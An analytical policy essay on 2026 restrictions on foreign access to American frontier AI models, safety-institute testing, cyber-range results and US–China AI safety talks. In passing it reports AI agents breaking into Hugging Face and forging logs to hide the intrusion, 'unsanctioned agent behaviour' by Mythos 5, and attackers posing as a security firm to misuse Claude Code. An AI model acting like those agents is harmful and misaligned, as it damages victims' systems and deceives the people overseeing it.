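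Membership gives no country a right of access to another's models. The American member is CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, which is part of the standards agency NIST. NIST (2026) wrote in February that CAISI would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network as well as for sound measurement. Those aims are easy to reconcile while members discuss methods, but harder once an American company has a model that other members want to test.

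The European AI Office has the legal power that the network lacks. Under Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act, it can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that refuse, by up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI cannot compel anyone. It relies on goodwill, which is easier for a tester without enforcement powers to win. RUSI reports that laboratories are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator.

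The AI Act lets the AI Office examine only models on the EU market. These include Fable 5, which Anthropic sells there, but arguably not a version of Mythos that Anthropic offers only to American organisations. Under an order like June's, a developer would also risk a European fine if it refused access to the AI Office's staff, who are foreign nationals, and American penalties if it granted it. The easiest way to avoid both would be to stop selling the model in Europe.

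### Testers and foreign staff during the June order

A British minister told the House of Lords that AISI had tested both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their launch, so the order could stop only later tests. No published account of the directive mentions an exemption for government testers, so it appears to have shut out British officials along with everyone else.

Whether it did so in practice is not public. Neither AISI nor Anthropic has said whether the institute kept a separate channel to the models or had a licence. The institute later published findings on what it called "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. This shows that the institute had worked with the model, but not that it had access between 12 and 30 June. The public record does not show whether the network's other foreign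 members had access in the first place.

The order barred Anthropic's foreign staff from Mythos 5 for fourteen days and from Fable 5 for eighteen. Permanent residents do not count as foreign persons, so in the United States the order would have mainly affected researchers on temporary visas. It also covered staff in London and other foreign offices.

Anthropic has not said how many people this affected or what safety work stopped. Researchers could continue with its older models, which were still available. But in the same weeks the company was training a new classifier to block the reported jailbreak. Testing a safeguard means attacking the model behind it, and a British or Indian specialist on the safeguards team could not lawfully have done that without a licence. So the order probably kept people from working on the fix that officials wanted. There are no public figures on whether foreign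 researchers later left or turned down jobs because of the order.

### The White House request of September

Britain's more serious loss of access came without any export control. On 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners without letting AISI test it first. Anthropic had never left the institute out before, and it gave access to similar American organisations. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only the week before. British officials feared that Washington alone would soon review frontier models, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*.

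*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) gives the likely explanation. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. An official told Politico that the purpose was to secure American systems first, and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". But AISI had just tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, so either the policy had allowed British tests once the Americans had finished, or it was newer than the official suggested.

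The request reportedly also covered Claude Opus 5.5 and two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on 22 September (Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). British testers could still buy access to publicly released models, but they lost the chance to find faults that the developer could fix before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in earlier tests of this kind.

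On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had reversed its request, 17 days after the request became public. By then Mythos 5.1 had been out for 40 days. The companies had complied even though it was only a request, which is unsurprising given that Anthropic had seen in June what an order could do. Chatham House had warned in July that such policy swings undermine global safety and governance.

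Britain and Canada renewed their AI security partnership on 13 October. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they promised to share information on frontier risks, using intelligence channels for sensitive reports, and to explore staff exchanges and coordinated tests. The partnership lets each country learn from the other's tests, but it won't produce results on an American model that neither can access.

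### Europe's wait for Mythos

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, could use Mythos 5 only from September. Boursorama's *L'UE peut enfin accéder à Mythos* (2026) dates the Commission's announcement to 10 September. Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic had promised the access three months earlier, so the access that seemed to have been granted in early June had only been promised. By the time ENISA got access, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which the EU still could not use. ENISA was also testing GPT-6 Astra.

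BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the talks lasted five months. The June order lasted 18 days, so it can directly explain only a small part of that time. Anthropic was cautious about Mythos from the start, and after June it was coordinating foreign access with the US government. How much each factor contributed to the delay is unclear.

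Elsewhere, access depended on the applicant and the model version. Japan's government and some of its financial institutions got the April version, Mythos Preview, days before the order, which did not name that version. There is no public list of the foreign banks or agencies that now have Mythos 5. The US government must approve the partner lists of both Project Glasswing and Daybreak, OpenAI's equivalent, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The White House calls participation voluntary, but people who spoke to CNBC disagree. A foreign bank that gets no answer therefore cannot tell whether Anthropic or the US government turned it down.

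Such a bank can use Fable 5, but its security team would often run into Fable's safeguards when checking the bank's own software.

### What early tests of Mythos and GPT-5.5 showed

AISI's cyber tests are the best public example of what a foreign tester learns from early access. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test, one of which is the capture-the-flag task, where a model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73 per cent of the time.

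The other tests use a cyber range, a simulated computer network built for practice attacks. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network. An attack on it has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them. AISI gave Mythos Preview ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens each. It finished three of them, becoming the first model to complete the range, and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview could not complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial control systems.

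AISI later tested a newer version of the same model and published the results in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

| Model | "The Last Ones" completed | "Cooling Tower" completed |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | No |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | No |

A government that had tested Mythos once and relied on that result would have missed the improvement. But with only ten attempts, chance alone would favour the newer version by this much or more nearly one time in five, even if both versions were equally good. The completion of the second range is better evidence that the model had improved.

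The institute also estimates the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that a model can complete four times out of five. In February it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. On that trend, over a delay of *d* months the best models improve by a factor of

2^(d ÷ 4.7)

At three months the factor is about 1.6, so the frontier could have moved by more than half while ENISA waited after the promise. AISI warns that the trend is uncertain. Only six of its tasks take experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded the trend and came close to the limit of what the tests could measure.

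The ranges are also easier than real targets. The attacker starts inside the network, nobody defends it, and the model is not penalised for setting off an alarm. The results show that Mythos could take over a small, badly protected company's network, but not whether it could do the same to a well-defended bank.

### Does restriction keep attackers away?

These results also support restricting access. A model that can take over a company's network in an afternoon is dangerous in the wrong hands, and each additional user might misuse it or have their password stolen. Matthew Ferren of the Council on Foreign Relations describes the White House's original strategy as a "window of opportunity" in which American companies and agencies would fix as many flaws as possible before adversaries had similar tools. He cites estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by three to eight months.

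A window helps only the defenders who get the model during it. Suppose that attackers have an equivalent open model 180 days after defenders could first have had the closed one, and that an electricity grid operator needs 90 days to find and fix its worst flaws:

days exposed = delay in access + repair time − attackers' lag

An operator with access on the first day finishes 90 days before the attackers catch up. One that gets access 156 days later finishes 66 days after they do. The 156 days is the time from the announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April to ENISA's access on 10 September. The other figures are invented, and an operator can fix many flaws without Mythos, but the example shows how a restriction that delays both attackers and allied defenders can leave the allies no better off.

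The June order is weak evidence for restriction, because similar abilities were still on sale. Foreigners could use GPT-5.5 throughout, and it had completed the simulated company attack as often as the first Mythos Preview. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026), published by Foreign Policy In Focus, concludes that the order did little for security. That seems right for those 18 days, though the newer Mythos was clearly stronger than GPT-5.5 on AISI's ranges. AISI's tests also measure ability, so they don't establish whether GPT-5.5's safeguards would have stopped an ordinary customer.

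Attackers also get around restrictions. Ferren writes that unauthorised people had reportedly used restricted models before the June order. In the autumn of 2025 a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code against about 30 targets by pretending to be a security company doing authorised tests. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Anthropic already refused customers in China, so a nationality rule would have added little protection. Checking whether the customer was a security company would have done more. This favours limited partner programmes over bans on foreigners.

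On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but used no new techniques, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

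The restriction may have failed, since attackers managed without Mythos, or it may have worked, since they had to use weaker tools and so produced nothing new. The report's evidence can't settle which is right, because nobody knows what would have happened that autumn if anyone could have bought Mythos. The report does show that limits on a few American models don't stop the most common attacks. Bans on foreign customers may even increase the illicit trade, since people who can't buy access openly have more reason to buy it from a reseller.

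The same evidence also weakens the case for early access somewhat. If updates and good passwords would have stopped nearly all of these attacks, most companies don't need Mythos yet. Early access most benefits the few companies whose software is unusual or whose failure would be disastrous, and the makers of widely used software.

### Exemptions for testers and defenders

A restriction can exempt people who test models or defend critical systems. Governments have already had to do this for hacking tools. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinates export controls, added "intrusion software" to its list. The definition was so vague that it covered tools security researchers use every day, and the US Commerce Department withdrew its first proposed rule after researchers protested. In 2017 the group exempted disclosing software flaws and responding to attacks.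 The American rule issued in 2021 has a licence exception that allows most such exports to most countries.

An exemption for frontier models would be easy to write. Lutnick could have put AISI, ENISA or the Japanese institute on his June list of approved organisations. The exemption could limit them to named staff using the model on Anthropic's computers, with every session recorded.

Officials can reasonably object that testers ask for deeper access than customers do, often with safeguards off, so a leak from a safety institute would be worse than one from an ordinary account. RUSI expects testers to need even deeper access as models improve. But an institute with a few dozen cleared evaluators is much easier to supervise than a programme with hundreds of companies.

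### Whether others would believe the results

If the United States tests every model first and alone, other governments must decide whether to trust its results. The events of June gave them little reason to do so. Anthropic says that CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, agreed that the company's safeguards were extraordinarily strong, while the same department was banning foreigners from the models as a danger to national security. The threshold for the American pre-release review is also classified, according to RUSI, so foreign governments can't check the results.

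Shared software such as Inspect lets another institute rerun a test exactly, but only if it has the model and the test. Even then, results vary by chance. Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 11 to 60 per cent, so two honest institutes could easily report quite different figures. An institute would need roughly 40 attempts with each model to distinguish a 30 per cent success rate from a 60 per cent one. At 100 million tokens an attempt, that is about 4 billion tokens per model, far more than a developer would supply for a short demonstration.

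Institutes could also check each other's work on a model they all have, as they did with Llama, and then rely more on each other's results for closed models. Or they could send observers. The UK and Canada are exploring staff exchanges, which would give Canadians who had worked with the British team more reason to trust its results. But an order like June's would have shut out a visiting observer at CAISI in the United States, because the observer would be a foreign national.

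For now, foreign governments can verify claims about Chinese open-weight models more easily than claims about the best American ones. Both CAISI and AISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and any other institute with enough chips can download the model and check the claims itself. The American review covers only closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). China's draft export rules could narrow this advantage if officials started refusing licences for the first release of very large models.

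## Safety talks between countries that restrict each other

In September 2026 Britain, a close American ally, lost early access to new American models for several weeks. In the same month the United States and China, which restrict each other's access to chips and minerals, agreed to hold regular talks on AI safety and warn each other of serious incidents. Rivals that restrict each other can therefore still reach agreements, though the restrictions may limit what they can agree on.

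### The record of 2026

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. They reached no concrete decisions and issued no joint statement, according to China-US Focus (2024). More than two years passed without another official round. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) calls this gap remarkable given how quickly the technology was changing. Trump and Xi agreed to restart the talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026.

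The United States and China wanted different things from their AI safety talks. Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, reports that the United States wanted to discuss AI-directed cyberattacks and had suggested asking laboratories in both countries to police themselves. It also planned to complain about Chinese companies distilling American models. Chinese officials regarded the talks as a major result for the next summit, and they worried that the United States regulated its most advanced models too loosely. The two countries' teams discussed AI during trade consultations on the weekend of 19 September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

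Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. In *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. These were seventh on the list. The White House published almost the same wording but called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. It said both leaders had agreed to use that name, as Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, but the Chinese ministry kept writing "AI".

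China published its draft export limits on 16 October, three weeks after the summit. The two governments were still making progress on notifying each other of incidents, according to PBS News. China's commerce ministry said one aim of the limits was to keep AI under human control, presenting a trade restriction as a safety measure, as Lutnick had done in June.

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Six days later, the Commerce Department announced its new rule on chips and remote computing. Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour.

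Official accounts of that meeting contain little about AI. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. It mentions no agreement on military AI. The next day, Bessent said in a television interview that the leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). An unsigned summary, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails" without describing them. The table shows who backs each commitment.

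| Commitment | American source | Chinese source |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks on AI risks | White House fact sheet, September | Foreign ministry text, September |
| Channel for AI incidents | White House fact sheet, September | Foreign ministry text, September |
| Exchanging methods for testing models before release | Bessent's prepared remarks, November | Absent from the September text and from Xinhua's November report |
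| Human involvement in major military operations | Bessent's interview, November | Only Xi's general call for human control |

The military understanding is the weakest of the four, even if Bessent described it accurately. It would allow a commander to order an attack and then let drones choose every target, because the commander was still "involved". The word "major" also exempts smaller operations, and nobody has said whether a cyberattack counts. By late November neither government had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). In November 2024 Biden and Xi made a narrower agreement, published by both governments, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

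The Trump administration has kept these talks well short of international rules. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reports. On the day he met Xi, Trump told foreign leaders that the United States opposed robust regulation of AI in any form, according to Bloomberg. China has pushed for international rules less strongly than its speeches at the United Nations might suggest. At the start of September it signed the Carolina Principles, an American-backed G20 agreement that discourages AI-specific rules.

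### What the incident channel leaves open

Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has said which incidents qualify or what each side must tell the other. EconoTimes (2026) reports in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* that it is also unclear who will staff the channel and what happens after an alert. Neither government appears to have announced that the November round took place as a separate meeting.

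A 1971 agreement between Washington and Moscow is a better comparison for the channel than their 1963 hotline, which some people have cited, because the agreement specified which incidents required contact. The two governments promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon.

An AI trigger is harder to define, but recent events suggest one. Chen reports that in July nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI models broke into the AI company Hugging Face and forged logs to hide the break-in. If similar agents broke into a Chinese power company's network, Chinese officials would see an attack by American software and might reasonably blame American intelligence. A quick message from Washington saying that a company had lost control of its agents, with enough technical detail for Beijing to check the claim, could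 prevent retaliation.

*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends that the channel cover only incidents where both countries share the risk: malfunctions, loss of control, theft, and misuse by criminals or terrorists. Other channels would handle attacks that one state blames on the other. The paper also recommends using the channel for routine exchanges, so that the people on both ends know each other before an incident occurs.

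Restrictions could keep companies from sharing technical details quickly in an emergency. A company under an order like June's would want the Commerce Department's permission before its engineers explained a model's failure to Chinese officials. Getting permission could take too long, so the two governments would do better to agree in advance on what companies may disclose.

### Have restrictions stopped the talks?

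No government is known to have postponed or cancelled a meeting in 2026 because of restrictions, which is some evidence that restrictions do not harm talks. In July a source familiar with the trade talks complained that China continued "to escalate and cause chaos" with measures against American companies, but preparations for Xi's visit continued (Axios, *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk*, 2026). Xi received Trump three days after the Commerce Department announced its chip rule, and met him at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

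The closest thing to a cancellation came a year earlier, on 10 October 2025, when Trump wrote that there seemed to be no reason to meet Xi. China had announced broad controls on rare earths the day before. The two met twenty days later and suspended several of the restrictions. When China has broken off security talks with the United States, it has usually been over Taiwan. In August 2022 it cancelled meetings between the two countries' navies and air forces after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited the island. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control because the United States was selling weapons to Taiwan.

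This year's chip rule did not disrupt security talks, but a restriction has done so at least once. In September 2018 the United States imposed sanctions on the Chinese military's procurement department for buying Russian weapons, and barred it from getting American export licences. China postponed talks between the two countries' joint staffs in protest.

The gap between the Geneva meeting and this year's talks is harder to interpret. The United States tightened its chip controls during those years, but it also changed presidents, and the new administration had little interest in AI safety at first. Unofficial talks continued, including a dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University. According to Brookings (2026), that dialogue survived periods of high tension because both sides saw a common interest in it, rather than because they trusted each other.

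This evidence is incomplete because governments do not announce the meetings they decided not to propose. Restrictions may also make the talks that do happen less useful. China can hardly expect to test Mythos, which Washington has kept from many of its own allies, so an exchange on "testing" has to be about methods, most of which are already public.

The talks also depend on the trade relationship more than their subject requires. Bessent negotiates on both AI and trade, and in October China's commerce ministry asked Washington to use the AI dialogue to discuss the American ban on Chinese AI in federal agencies. If such requests became routine, officials meant to discuss runaway agents would spend their time on market access. The wider trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and it is unclear whether the dialogue could survive without it.

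### Have restrictions bought concessions?

Bessent argued in May that the American lead in AI gave Washington leverage. He doubted that China and the United States would be discussing AI at all if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Beijing wanted to forestall new American tariffs and export controls, according to CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), which fits his argument.

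There is no public case of Washington relaxing a control in return for a Chinese safety commitment, though such a trade should exist if restrictions gave Washington leverage over safety. In 2025 the United States let chip sales resume after China loosened its limits on magnets, but safety was not part of that deal. In 2026 China agreed to the dialogue and the incident channel without getting better chips. Nvidia's H200 is still the most advanced chip China may buy, and in November Washington made it harder for Chinese companies to rent more advanced ones.

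The simplest explanation is that China wanted the talks for its own reasons. Its internet regulator publicly warned in August or early September about extreme risks of losing control of AI, and an American accident could hurt China as easily as a Chinese one. A commentary linked to Chinese state media insisted that any limits on frontier AI should apply equally to both countries' models, a demand more about fairness than about chips.

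China may still have hoped that cooperation would earn it some restraint. If so, the November rule will have disappointed it. This is a drawback of using restrictions this way, because a government that cooperates to avoid a penalty loses that reason to cooperate if the penalty comes anyway. The United States would also have trouble trading away its controls, because it tells other WTO members that the controls are essential to its security. That claim would be less convincing if it exchanged them for promises about something else.

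### The Cold War comparison

Bessent says that the military understanding has "nothing to do with competition". American governments treated the two separately for decades during the Cold War. From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies coordinated limits on selling technology to communist countries through a committee known as CoCom. In those years, Washington and Moscow agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground (1963), limit their missile defences (1972) and give up a class of missiles (1987).

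The United States sometimes restricted trade with the Soviet Union and negotiated arms control with it at nearly the same time. On 18 June 1982 President Reagan extended a ban on supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline to cover the foreign subsidiaries of American companies. Eleven days later American and Soviet negotiators opened talks on cutting long-range nuclear weapons. America's allies objected to the ban more than the Soviets did. Britain and France ordered companies on their territory to fulfil their Soviet contracts, and Reagan lifted the sanctions that November. In 1987 American officials were furious to learn that a Toshiba subsidiary had sold the Soviet navy machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers, but the United States still signed a missile treaty with Moscow that December.

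Arms control did break down at times, but over military actions rather than export restrictions. President Carter asked the Senate in January 1980 to delay considering a missile treaty because the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan, and he tightened controls on technology exports for the same reason. Soviet negotiators walked out of arms talks in November 1983 over new American missiles in Europe.

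From 1957, scientists from both sides met at the Pugwash conferences, which Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* credits with influencing several of the treaties. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue now plays a similar role, but it has produced nothing comparable to a treaty.

The Cold War comparison is encouraging for a hotline but much less so for limits on AI itself. CoCom restricted computers and machine tools, while the arms control treaties limited missiles, which each side built for itself and could count in the other's territory by satellite. In AI, an agreement to limit very large training runs would have to count the same chips that the United States restricts. To take part honestly, China would have to declare the chips it had smuggled in or rented abroad, and Washington could use the declaration to close those routes. China therefore has a reason to hide the information that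 such an agreement would need, and each new restriction strengthens that reason.

The American and Chinese economies are also more entangled than the American and Soviet economies were. The Soviet Union sold little that American factories needed, so it could not answer a technology ban with anything like China's limits on rare earths. Each new American control now risks a Chinese response that ends up on the leaders' agenda alongside AI safety.

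### More developers, more parties to an agreement

Restrictions may also increase the number of countries that a safety agreement needs to include. A government that expects to lose access to foreign models has a reason to build its own. If it succeeds, any agreement will need to include it too, and it will be reluctant to slow down after spending so much to catch up.

A small calculation shows how quickly this matters. Suppose that *n* countries agree to pause training for six months, that each country thinks each of the others has a chance *p* of keeping its word, and that the chances are independent. A country gains *G* if everybody pauses and loses *L* if it pauses while somebody else cheats. Pausing is worthwhile if

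p^(n − 1) > L ÷ (G + L)

If the loss from falling behind is twice the gain from a joint pause, the right-hand side is two-thirds. At *p* = 0.9, a country with one partner is 90 per cent sure that the pause will hold. With three partners it is 73 per cent sure, which is enough. With four it is 66 per cent sure, which is just too low, so the agreement fails even though every member is probably honest. Inspections that raised *p* to 0.95 would let as many as eight countries take part.

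*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a mathematical model of teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. In the model, adding teams can make a disaster more likely because each one is tempted to skimp on safety to win. Teams that know more about each other's capabilities can also take greater risks, since a team that knows it is slightly behind has the most to gain from cutting corners. This problem may arise when countries exchange test scores, but not when they exchange safety techniques.

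One argument that restrictions help safety talks is that they keep the number of parties small. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends a bilateral channel partly because fewer parties are easier to coordinate and have fewer competing agendas. None of the national programmes in Europe, Asia or the Gulf has yet produced a frontier model, so for now an agreement on the newest models needs few signatories beyond the United States and China.

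That reply holds for chip controls, which make frontier models harder to build, but not for cutting allies off from hosted models. The June order was therefore the wrong kind of restriction for anyone who wants few parties to a future agreement.

Neither kind does much about models that are already public. Open-weight models are about half a year behind the best closed ones at hacking. An agreement to pause would not cover people who had already downloaded a dangerous model, and a great many people could do so within months of each advance.

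Nuclear history suggests another way to limit the number of countries that build frontier models. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within about a decade. Nine have them today. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries that gave up the weapons kept a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and American allies such as West Germany and Japan also had American protection. The equivalent for AI would be dependable access to frontier models for countries that choose not to build their own, which a bank in Warsaw lacks if it can lose its model on a Friday evening.

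### Countries without a frontier developer

Most countries have no frontier developer and no part in the American–Chinese talks. They can sign or refuse to sign declarations at the AI summits, which began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, but this seldom changes what a large power does. In Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign a declaration that China, India and dozens of other countries had accepted, with no visible consequences for either.

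Other countries have more weight at the United Nations, where each has a vote. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe AI and then a Chinese one on helping poorer countries develop their own capacity, both without opposition. In 2025 it created a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue on governance. In February 2026 it appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. But such resolutions are not binding, so a majority cannot make the United States share a model or pause its development.

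These countries can contribute more through practical help than through their signatures. Malaysia and the Gulf states host large numbers of advanced chips, so any limit on very large training runs would need their help to count and inspect data centres. Neutral places can bring rivals together. Geneva hosted the 2024 talks, and in 2025 Singapore gathered researchers from China, the United States and elsewhere to agree on priorities for safety research. Countries also hold evidence when a foreign model attacks their systems, as Australia did after the Medicare breach. A government in that position could refuse to share its logs unless the developer's government promised to warn it next time.

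Governments have made such a bargain before. Five months after the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, they adopted a convention that obliges a country to notify any other country that a nuclear accident might affect. Both superpowers signed it, along with many countries that had no nuclear weapons or reactors. The American–Chinese channel includes no promises to third countries, even though an escaped AI agent could harm them just as easily.

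China has been courting these countries. At a conference in Shanghai on 17 July, it formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly from the Global South (Asia Times, 2026). The order against Anthropic five weeks earlier must have made China's offer more attractive. But China had promoted AI cooperation with poorer countries since at least its 2024 resolution, so the order is unlikely to be the main reason they signed.

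Few if any governments seem to have changed their position on AI safety because they lost access in June. None is known to have switched its vote, left the network of safety institutes or refused to sign a summit text over the order. The UN majority for a scientific panel already existed in February, before the order. But the order lasted only 18 days, so it is a weak test of how losing access affects safety talks. Governments cut off for years may start to ask for access in return for the inspections and incident reports that a safety agreement would need from them.
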